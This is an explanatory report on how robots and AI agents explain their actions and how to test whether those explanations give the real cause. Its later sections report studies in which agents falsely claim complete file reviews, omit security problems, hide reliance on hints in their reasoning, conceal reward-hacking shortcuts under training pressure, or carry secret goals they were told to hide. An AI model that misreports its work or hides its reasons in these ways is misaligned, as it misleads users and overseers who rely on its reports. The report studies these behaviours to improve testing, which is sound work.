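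Memories designed to improve a robot's performance are often unsuitable for explanations. The robot in *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025) clears its short-term memory after each task and writes a summary to long-term memory after a successful one. This helps it plan similar tasks, but a user is more likely to ask about a failure, for which there may be no summary. The software agents in *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) go further by learning how to think in each type of situation, so that they can work without an ever-growing history. The paper credits retrieval with keeping the original evidence accessible, which matters most when a past event has to serve as evidence, as it always does in an explanation of a past action.

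### A second model that imitates the controller

A builder can use a log of many of the neural controller's inputs and outputs to train a second model, rather than describing the log itself. The second model learns to predict the controller's outputs from its inputs, and it must be simple enough for software to turn its calculations into sentences.

A linear model tree is one example. It divides situations into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and has a short formula for each group. In an invented tree for the care robot, one group might contain all situations in which somebody is within two metres, with this formula:

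*speed in metres per second = 0.1 + 0.3 × distance in metres*

If the woman is one metre away, the tree predicts a speed of 0.4 metres per second. The robot can answer, "I slowed down because you were one metre away." If she asks what it would have done at two metres, it can answer that it would have driven at 0.7 metres per second. The calculation takes almost no time and needs no network. Marfil and colleagues list work by Gjærum and colleagues that uses linear model trees in this way to find out, in real time, what would have changed a black-box model's output.

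The tree needs named inputs, such as the distance to a person. A controller that works directly from camera images has no such input, so the builder needs additional software to estimate the distance from the image. The tree's explanations can then refer only to the quantities the builder has chosen. If the controller makes the system slow down because of reflections and the tree contains only distances, its explanation for every such slowdown will be a distance.

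An imitation model will also make some wrong predictions. If it matched the controller in 95% of cases and the controller made ten decisions a second, it would be wrong 30 times a minute. These errors are likely to be concentrated in unusual situations, which had few training examples and which users are most likely to ask about. To avoid giving explanations based on these errors, the robot can run the imitation model alongside the controller and reply that it doesn't know the reason whenever their outputs differ.

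That check doesn't help when both models produce the same speed for different reasons. The woman might always use a walking frame, for example, and the network might react to the frame while the tree uses her distance. The tree would predict the speed correctly until the robot met a visitor without a frame and failed to slow down. The earlier explanations would have given the woman false confidence that the robot would slow down for anybody.

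### Models that write their reasons before acting

In some newer systems, the model that controls the robot can also write text. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) divides large, general-purpose robot models by what they produce. Control models generate motor commands, so there is nothing for a user to read. Planning models produce a series of smaller goals for another controller to carry out, and may generate explanations. Integrated models do both, and can reason internally and explain failures. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A buyer should therefore ask to see a particular product's explanations instead of relying on its category.

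A driving model can work in a similar way. In an invented example, a car approaches a parked van with a cyclist ahead. The model receives the camera images and writes, "The cyclist may move out to pass the van. Slow down and leave room." It then generates the car's path with this text as part of its input, and the software saves the text with a timestamp. When the passenger asks half a minute later why the car slowed down, the screen can immediately show her the saved text.

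Without the saved text, the model would have to produce an explanation afterwards from the recorded images and speeds, including those from after 14:03:10. If the van's door opened just after the car slowed down, the model might well write that the car slowed down because of the door. A passenger would find this convincing because she saw the door open too. The text saved at 14:03:10 can't contain this mistake, because the door was still closed then.

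But reasoning that comes before an action doesn't necessarily cause it. The model might have generated the same path with different text or none. This is a particular risk if its training examples combined recordings of human drivers with reasons that other people added later. The model can then learn to imitate both the driving and the reasons without connecting them. Researchers can measure the text's influence by changing it and checking whether the path changes.

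The saved text also has gaps. The model may write only once every few seconds, while a lower-level controller adjusts the steering many times a second, so there may be no text for a sudden swerve. If a separate emergency system brakes, the text will describe a plan that the car didn't carry out. The model also writes before anyone has asked a question. The passenger may want to know why the car didn't overtake, and the text about the cyclist answers that only indirectly. If the software uses another language model to adapt the text to her question, that second model is a narrator with the same weaknesses as any other.

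### Asking a language model why it acted

The explanation that takes the least work to build is a self-report, in which the language model that chose an action also explains it. When a user asks a software agent, "Why did you buy a bus ticket?", the model writes its answer from the text of the session so far, which includes the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. Some internal values from the original calculation may still be in memory, but nothing in the ordinary design makes the model report them as reasons. In a new session, only the saved text is left.

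The model can therefore answer any question, even when it has no basis for the answer. If it chose the bus because the bus company came first in the search results, it may still write that the bus was the cheapest, which is the kind of reason people usually give. When the care robot replies "I don't know", the user can see where its knowledge ends, but a model's self-report has no such limit unless the builder adds one.

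### What a record of tool calls can answer

The activity record of a software agent lists its calls to tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that edits files, with their results. It can be used to answer "What did you do?" precisely, for example by showing that the agent searched for trains at 9:02, opened a bus company's website at 9:03 and paid €14 at 9:05. The software that runs the tools should write the record, because a record written by the language model is just another self-report.

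OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses such records for Codex, its programming agent. When security software reports that Codex has done something unusual, a second AI agent examines the original request, the tool calls, their results, any approvals and any network connections that the rules blocked. It passes its analysis to the security team, which has to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents. The analysis is a narrated log for experts, who can check the entries themselves.

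OpenAI finds that the logs help to explain what both the user and the agent intended. They are better evidence of the user's intention because they can include the request in the user's own words. This requires prompt logging to be switched on, as it is in the sample configuration. Without the prompt, a log might show that the agent deleted a folder but not that the user had told it to.

The record can also answer "why" questions when the cause is outside the language model. If the user asks why the agent didn't send an email, the record may show that she refused permission, that the mail server returned an error or that a rule blocked the connection. Any of these is a sufficient explanation. But the record doesn't explain choices made by the model itself, such as taking the bus when a train was available.

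A record of the agent's actions can still expose some false reasons. If the agent writes that it compared the prices of three companies and the record shows a visit to only one website, the explanation is wrong. If the record shows visits to all three companies' websites, the explanation is possible but unproven, since the agent could have looked at the prices and ignored them.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

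OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which both went on sale in September 2026, work in the background on their own cloud computers and use the accounts their owners connect. Because the owners often see only the result, they need an activity record more than someone who watches a chatbot answer a question does.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users decide what a dot may do on its own, and can review its work, give feedback, change its direction and pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists the review and approval of actions among the controls, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. These controls let a user see what a dot has produced and stop it, but reviewing a finished presentation doesn't tell her why the dot left out a customer's complaint. In the newsletter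 article *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners Since ChatGPT*, Karo (2026), a product manager, complains that dots hide their reasoning and that this could hinder learning. This is one user's opinion, but it concerns a dot's reasons for acting, which an activity record can't supply.

OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent showed more. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page describes an activity view of the agent's written reasoning and actions, and a second view of its virtual desktop. According to OpenAI, the agent's browsing history and screenshots stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. A user who wondered about a booking could therefore look at the screenshot of the page where the agent made it. This would take longer than the few seconds intended for level 3, but she could check the facts herself.

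Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the user's cloud computer as the "system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse. All contact with the outside world passes through a separate program, Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). If Sentinel kept a record of these decisions, that record would be good evidence of what Muse did and of why an action didn't go ahead, but it wouldn't contain Muse's reasons for proposing the action.

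An approval request gives the user a chance to ask "why?" while she can still prevent the action. But Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving reflexively. A user who has approved 40 harmless requests will probably not ask about the next one.

Muse's actions are harder to explain later because it can start swarms of subordinate agents and edit itself. A record of only the main agent's calls would leave out much of the work. If Muse has edited itself since the action, a self-report comes from a different version of the agent, and the record would need to identify the version that acted.

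For companies, Microsoft is previewing an activity view in Microsoft 365 Copilot that shows what each of a user's agents is working on, its results and any problems. Like the other histories, it is most useful for answering "what" questions.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ in when an explanation requires work or computing. An imitation model takes work before the product goes on sale and again whenever the controller changes. Written reasoning requires extra computing for every decision, although users will ask about very few of them. Narration and self-reports require little of either until somebody asks, but then the user has to wait for a language model.

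| Design | Delay after the question | Main cost | What it covers | Typical false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrated log | Several seconds; 3.88 on average for Gebellí and colleagues | Storage, and one or more model calls per question | Whatever the log contains | Presents two events in sequence as cause and effect |
| Imitation model | Almost none | Fitting the model and updating it | "Why" and "what if", in terms of the chosen quantities | Predicts the right action from the wrong factor |
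| Reasoning written before acting | Almost none if the software shows the saved text | Extra computing for every decision | Decisions for which the model wrote text | Gives a reason that had no effect on the action |
| Self-report | Usually seconds | One model call per question | Any question | Gives a plausible reason with no basis |

For a robot with a neural controller, a narrated log is the most practical choice, provided the narrator may use "because" only where the log records a cause, such as a press of the emergency stop. In other cases, it can report the sequence without interpreting it: "I slowed down just after I detected someone in the hall." The listener will probably assume a connection anyway, but the robot hasn't asserted one. An imitation model is worth adding if the controller has a few well-defined inputs and users often ask what-if questions.

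A software agent should answer from its activity record first and label anything it adds as the model's own account. It could answer the question about the ticket with, "I looked at one train site and one bus site, then bought the bus ticket for €14. I have no record of why I chose the bus." The user can then check the train fare herself if the price matters to her.

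## Testing whether an explanation gives the real cause

A language model can write a fluent reason without any information about the real one, and a trace can lack the entry that records the real cause. Either can lead to a false answer, which does not meet IEEE 7001's requirement for honesty. Winikoff and colleagues argue that a function that invents reasons can mislead people and so be worse than no function. Suppose the hospital delivery robot has stopped because a drawer of medicines is unlocked. If it gives no answer, a nurse will look for the problem herself, but if it tells her that it is waiting for the lift, she will walk away.

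### Wrong, incomplete and vague answers

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped because a drawer has not locked. If it answers that a bed is in the way, it has named the wrong cause. If a bed is also in the way and the robot mentions only the bed, the answer is true but omits a cause, and the robot still won't move after the nurse moves the bed. The answer "I stopped for operational reasons" is also true, but it would be true of any stop, so no test could show it to be false.

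A tester should count these faults separately because they need different repairs. A wrong cause suggests an error in the trace or in the software's search of it. An omission may come from a rule that selects only one cause, and a vague answer may come from the wording. The tester can easily find vague answers by checking how many of the robot's five possible causes each answer fits. "Operational reasons" fits all five, while "a bed is blocking the corridor" fits one. The tester should carry a staff badge during these tests because the robot's specification allows vaguer answers for people without one.

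### Three ways to test an answer

The cheapest test is to compare the answer with the trace. For each cause in the answer, the tester looks for a matching entry from before the action. If there is none, the explanation has no support. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on monitoring software agents, turns this comparison into a formula for one common falsehood, the report that a task is complete when it isn't:

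*φ<sub>exec</sub>(x, τ) < φ<sub>report</sub>(x, R)*

The left side is 1 if the trace *τ* supports the conclusion that the agent completed instruction *x*, and 0 otherwise. The right side is 1 if the final report *R* claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent meant to deceive. A report can still be faithful when the agent searched the web instead of using the file it was given, as long as the report discloses this.

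A robot that builds its explanations from its trace will nearly always pass a test that compares them with that trace, even when a sensor error has put a false entry in it. The tester therefore needs an independent record, such as footage from a camera in the corridor. If the robot says it stopped because a bed was in the corridor, matching footage confirms that the bed was there but not that it caused the robot to stop.

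The tester can instead plant a known cause, for example by leaving a drawer unlocked so that the robot stops, and see whether the robot names it. She must first run the same trip with the drawer locked to confirm that the robot doesn't stop then too. Because she knows what the explanation should include, she can detect omissions as well as wrong causes, though she can plant only the causes she has thought of.

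The third test is to replay the episode without the cause that the robot named, keeping everything else the same. If the robot now drives on, the named cause made a difference. Winikoff and colleagues suggest this kind of check for explanations from a separate model, where the stated reasons may not match the real ones. *Position* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by changing the factors in the prompt that were decisive according to the model's reasoning. If that reasoning was faithful, the model's behaviour should change in the way the reasoning implies.

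Which parts of the system are tested depends on what the tester removes. Deleting the robot's stored belief "a bed is in the way" tests only its decision program, while removing the bed from a simulated corridor also tests the software that recognises objects. She should also replay each episode several times without changing anything. If the robot sometimes drives on with the bed still there, its driving on after she removes the bed is only weak evidence that the bed made it stop.

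### When either of two causes would have been enough

The replay test can reject a true explanation. Suppose a bed is blocking the corridor, a drawer is unlocked, and either would stop the robot. The robot says it stopped because of the bed. When the tester replays the run without the bed, the robot still stops because of the drawer, so the bed seems to have been irrelevant.

The result would be the same if the robot could easily have driven round the bed, which would make the answer false. The tester has to try every combination to tell these cases apart.

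| What the tester leaves in place | If either cause is enough | If only the drawer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bed and unlocked drawer | Stops | Stops |
| Unlocked drawer | Stops | Stops |
| Bed | Stops | Stops only in the first case: here it drives on |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on |

The run with only the bed shows whether the explanation gives the real cause. Testing every combination of two possible causes takes four runs, but with five causes it takes 32, so a tester will usually test only the causes that the trace shows were present.

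Timing can complicate this further. The robot might detect the unlocked drawer and stop ten metres before it reaches the bed. The bed played no part in this stop, but the runs still match the middle column because the bed alone would also have stopped the robot. The tester can discover this by recording where the robot stops as well as whether it stops. It stops in the same place if the bed is removed, but ten metres further on if the drawer fault is removed.

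### An invented test of the delivery robot

Suppose a hospital takes 200 recorded stops, removes the cause that the robot named for each, and replays them in a simulator. The behaviour changes in 164 cases, or 82%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

*0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.82 ± 0.053*

so the true rate is probably between about 77% and 87%. This assumes that the 200 stops are a random, independent sample. If many of them involved the same bed in the same corridor, the uncertainty would be greater.

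The named cause made a difference in 82% of the stops. Some of the other 36 answers (18%) may have named the wrong cause, but others may be correct, because a second cause could have kept the robot where it was. The hospital should therefore replay these 36 stops with only the named cause in place.

The 164 answers may also be incomplete. For example, the robot might stop at a bed only because its battery is too low for the other route. If it mentions the bed but not the battery, it will still pass the test, because removing the bed lets it drive on.

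To measure omissions, the hospital stages 40 episodes in which a bed is in the way and a drawer is also unlocked, after confirming that each problem stops the robot by itself. The answer mentions the drawer in 22 episodes, or 55%, with an interval of about 15 points either way. In the other 18, a nurse would move the bed and then wait, but the unlocked drawer would still keep the robot from moving. Both problems fit within the 25-word limit, since "I stopped because a bed is blocking the corridor and drawer two is not locked" has 15 words.

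This figure applies only to stops with two causes. If those made up 5% of all stops, the robot would omit a cause of this kind in about 2% of all stops. Averaging 82% and 55% into a single accuracy score would be a mistake, because they measure different faults in different kinds of episode.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to language models on a much larger scale in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They compared agents' final reports with the records of their tool calls. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in the text of all the files at once, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

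The test leniently counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, the agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. Of the other 774 runs, they disclosed the gap in 152, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. So 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

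Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring the agents to share the work with subordinate agents increased coverage, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Agents' reports also often omit security problems. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in settings where a planted file takes the place of a genuine software module. The agents ran the planted code in 62 trials. They expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but their final reports mentioned the security issue in only 13.

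These findings concern an agent's reports of what it did, which it could have looked up in its own record. They don't directly measure whether its explanations of why it acted are true, but those are harder for the agent to check, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

To test answers to "why" questions, researchers mostly plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and average rates for individual models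 ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied widely with the type of hint.

| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
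| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The measured rates also depended heavily on the method of judging. A different procedure, which searched for keywords first, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases, and gave Qwen3.5-27B 98.9% instead of 68.3%. Two products' faithfulness rates are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both. Chen and colleagues had earlier found a rate of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

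A user often sees only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to choose an answer, not to justify it. Either way, a builder who shows users only the final answer leaves out much of the relevant information.

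The choice of planted cause can also distort the result. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful ones in fewer than 2%. Most causes of a robot's behaviour are ordinary and helpful, so a test that plants only harmful ones could make the robot's explanations look much more complete than they are.

Agents also get much of their information from tools, such as a search of the user's e-mail. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by giving 15 openly available models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some clues stated the views outright, and others only implied them, for example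 through an e-mail exchange.

Gema and colleagues then calculated how often a model adapted its answer to her views without recording that decision in its reasoning:

*unmentioned adoption = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)*

If half of the answers followed the clue and the reasoning omitted the decision in 40% of those, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. For every model, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool, although the wording was the same. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views. Both conditions apply to a consumer agent that works through somebody's messages.

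Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between the two channels narrowed for seven models but widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

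*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. But it also cites a study of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The reasoning for a difficult route through a busy hospital therefore deserves more confidence than the reasoning for a choice the model could have made without writing anything.

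### How training changes what models disclose

Training can also reduce what a model's reasoning discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

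Over the same run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts increased by 26% in the solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure was probably responsible. The run was not part of any production model, but it shows that training a robot's software on the reasons it writes may teach it to leave out unwelcome ones.

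Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, can have a milder version of this effect. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a method that improves a model's written instructions without changing the model. Improved instructions that led to frequent shortcuts usually described them in detail. Models that had learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently, and generally in passing. Builders can therefore inspect learned behaviour more easily if they keep it in written instructions where possible.

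Researchers have also trained models to admit faults. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer and then admits the error when the user asks whether the answer was true. They then gave the model longer tasks, with a secret goal and orders to conceal it. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though these were much more expensive.

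When Li and colleagues asked the original model whether it had a hidden goal, it always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted its hidden goal, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions elicited 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

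This is encouraging, but the test was narrower than asking a system why it did something. The secret goal was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. It reported the goal whether or not it had acted on it, so it could name a cause that had no effect. Questioning worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question and moved to more open ones, while starting with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. Users of a robot will ask open questions. The training also left the model just as likely to pursue the secret goal.

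Some causes come from a model's training rather than its instructions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained seven hidden behaviours into models, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. They then added a small component that makes the model describe what it has learned. This method detected all seven behaviours, whereas an earlier one missed some and reported wrong ones instead. The new method still reported wrong behaviours, but about half as often. It requires the model and its training data, so it is a tool for manufacturers. It reveals general tendencies, so a tester would still have to find out whether one of them caused a particular action.

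### Proof or tested reliability

Some researchers want more than success rates. Leue and colleagues want explanations to be deducible from provably correct models. They cite Schwammberger, one of the three, who argued in earlier work that explanations can be trustworthy only if the whole engineering process supports them. The case for proof is strongest for rare events, because a test covers only a sample of situations, and the stop that leads to an accident may not resemble any of them. A user also can't tell a false explanation from a true one when she hears it, so an average of 82% gives her little help in judging a particular explanation.

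A robot that gives 300 correct answers in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, a hospital where staff ask 50 questions a day would get about one false answer every two days.

The scoresheet for explainable systems by Winikoff and colleagues records whether the reliability of explanations is low or high, and what the developer did to ensure it. They have high confidence in explanations that come directly from the decision-making software or from a log of what it did and the factors it considered. For explanations from a separate model, they accept a systematic method of deriving that model and tests that vary the stated reasons. They don't require a proof in either case.

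The disagreement depends largely on what a proof could cover. A manufacturer could prove that the delivery robot's software always selects the trace entry that triggered a stop, but not that the camera will recognise every bed, because there is no complete mathematical description of what beds look like in hospital corridors. For a language model that chooses its own actions, there isn't even an agreed description of its reasons to check a proof against. A rule that allowed only proven explanations would therefore exclude most robots that use cameras, including some whose answers are nearly always right.

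Tested reliability is enough for a stopped delivery robot, because staff can quickly check for a bed and a wrong answer usually causes only a short delay. It is less adequate when the user can't check the answer and may be harmed by acting on it, for example when a robot explains why it has withheld a medicine. In such cases the manufacturer should prove what it can, such as the link between trace and answer, and test the rest with planted causes. It also has to repeat the tests after each software change, because a success rate applies only to the version tested.

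## Designing a test of users' judgement

An explanation can be true without helping the person who hears it. A nurse may like the delivery robot's answers and believe she understands it, yet still leave it in front of a fire door when it breaks down. To find out whether a "why" function improves her judgement, the manufacturer has to test her decisions as well as ask her opinion. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes separate methods for assessing users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their trust and reliance, and the joint performance of person and system.

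### What each measure can show

Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure. On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, printed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), users rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, useful to their goals and so on. The ratings are worth collecting because people may stop using a function they dislike. One statement on the scale is that the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to, but a user who agrees with it shows only that she thinks her judgement is good.

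Perceived understanding has the same limit. *Selective Explanations* (2023) measures it with one statement, "I feel I had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions." *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) contrasts claiming to understand with demonstrating understanding, for example by carrying out a particular action. Taking a test can also change what users claim. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) mentions a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their understanding lower after a test of their mental model.

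A tester can check understanding by stopping a video of the robot and asking what it will do next, a method called forward simulation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people practise on 20 curves with feedback, then predict how a simulated AI would classify 20 more. Good predictions are evidence of a useful mental model, but not always of a correct one. In the group given fully correct explanations, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, yet nine of them described the wrong rule and two found no rule. Predicting what a robot will do also differs from judging what it should do, since a nurse may correctly predict that the robot will turn left at the lift without realising that it should turn right.

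In a fault-spotting test, participants say whether the system behaved properly in each episode. This is closer to the decision they face in practice, provided the tester settles beforehand what counts as a fault. The test doesn't show whether they would do the right thing after spotting a fault, such as pressing the stop button. A low score may also have little to do with the explanations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces, too little time, and lack of attention, motivation or training among the reasons why people miss signs of a problem.

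Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's behaviour when it is right and questioning it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures of it for people who make a decision, receive advice from an AI and then decide again:

- *relative AI-reliance* = the share of cases in which the user adopts the AI's correct advice, out of those in which her first decision was wrong and the advice was right
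- *relative self-reliance* = the share of cases in which she keeps her correct decision, out of those in which her first decision was right and the advice was wrong

These measures suit a doctor who uses a diagnosis program. Somebody watching a robot has usually made no decision beforehand, but the tester can ask whether she would intervene, let her hear the explanation and then ask again. This shows whether the explanation changed her mind in the right direction. However, stating a first decision may make her think harder than she would in a busy corridor.

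### Questionnaires and their limits

The Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS) measures how transparent a robot seems to people. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues developed it with 1,223 participants in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024). They began with 64 statements about four aspects of transparency: how well the robot explains itself, how easily people can tell what it is doing, how predictable it is, and how well they understand how it works in general. 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot driving to its charging station and rated the statements from 1 to 7. The researchers grouped statements that people rated alike, and dropped those that did not clearly fit a group or largely repeated others. This left 26 statements in three groups.

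| Part of TOROS | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "I feel confident in predicting the robot's next moves." |

To validate the scale, researchers translated it into German and Italian and showed 901 more people a video of the robot Pepper behaving either transparently or opaquely. Ratings of the two videos were about two standard deviations apart, a very large difference. People who gave higher ratings also tended to trust and accept the robot more. The three groups of statements fitted the English and Italian answers well but the German ones less well. Speakers of different languages also seem to respond to some statements differently, so a manufacturer shouldn't directly compare average scores from Germany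 and Italy.

TOROS is therefore a reasonable way to measure how transparent a robot seems. But the participants saw only pictures and videos, and didn't have to predict an action or find a fault. They rated the robot in the video after it had reached its goal, when ordinary behaviour can seem more predictable than it was. A robot that gave a clear but false reason for every stop could still score highly on explainability. The scale is also hard to use in comparisons, because people who received no explanations can't sensibly rate how useful the explanations were.

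Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared people's ratings of their own ability to predict a system with how well they actually predicted it. Their questionnaire has six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." In one study, 200 people saw 20 decisions by a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Their ratings barely correlated with the share of predictions they got right (r = 0.05). When the researchers made the program partly random, people predicted it less well but felt just as able to predict it. However, an analysis that took other factors into account found that people with higher ratings predicted somewhat better, and that people who trusted the program more predicted it worse.

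Baer and colleagues found a similar gap with statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which they note has not been psychometrically validated. On average, the ratings correlated only weakly with correct predictions (0.24 at most). In the two groups with the least accurate explanations, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were hardly better than coin tosses.

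Better wording can't fully solve this problem, because a nurse who has overlooked a fault can't take it into account when she rates her own understanding.

### Setting up the test

The test has to include faulty episodes, because otherwise the tester cannot distinguish good judgement from blind acceptance. In his study of contrastive explanations, Winikoff asked people whether a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone had done what they should. He presented none of the six scenarios as a fault, so a "yes" showed confidence in the system but not an ability to notice errors. The tester should also include correct episodes that look odd, such as a robot waiting in an empty corridor for a lift, and faulty ones that look normal, such as a robot carrying the wrong medicine. If every fault looked strange, participants could find the faults without any explanation.

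The test should use explanations generated by the finished function, including any false ones. Testing with carefully written, entirely true explanations would show what an ideal function could achieve, not what this one does.

The tester then randomly assigns each participant to one of three groups, which get no explanation, a plain activity record, or the "why" function. For a stop in the corridor, the record might read "14:03:10 obstacle detected; 14:03:11 stopped." Comparing the function with no explanation shows whether it helps, and comparing it with the record shows whether a spoken sentence helps more than the facts alone. If nurses judge just as well from the record, the manufacturer may need only a screen to display it. Each participant should be in only one group, because what she learned about the robot from earlier explanations would affect her later judgements.

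Participants with the "why" function must be free to decide when to ask. If the tester shows everyone an explanation after every episode, the test measures the value of the explanations but not of providing them on demand. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, 21.3% of those who could try out the program on sentences of their own never did so. The tester should keep participants who never ask in the results, because those who ask may be more careful to begin with, and counting only them would make the function look better than it is.

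The software should record how often each participant asks for an explanation, in which episodes, and whether she asks before or after deciding. Suppose nurses ask about most of the correct stops that look odd but only four of the 20 faults. Even perfect explanations could then reveal only those four faults, which would be a reason to add explanations that appear without a request.

Finally, the participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Winikoff recruited adults online, and of the 104 whose answers he analysed, 72 were under 35 and none was 75 or older. Baer and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree. Such samples are useful for a first trial, but they are a poor guide to the judgement of an elderly woman with a care robot. The delivery robot's manufacturer needs nurses, porters and cleaners, preferably with other work to do during the test,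 as they would have on the ward.

Recruiting participants is expensive. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy, so three groups would require about 150 hospital staff. A small manufacturer could start with fewer people, but it would detect only large effects. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that results may not carry over from one setting to another and that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests.

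### An invented example with 40 episodes

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of nurses watch the delivery robot in 20 faulty and 20 correct episodes, and flag any that they think went wrong. Only one group can press the "Why?" button to get explanations. The table shows the results for a typical nurse in each group.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
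| Faulty episodes flagged (hits) | 12 | 10 |
| Faulty episodes missed | 8 | 10 |
| Correct episodes flagged (false alarms) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct episodes accepted | 14 | 18 |
| Correct judgements out of 40 | 26 | 28 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.14 | 0.64 |

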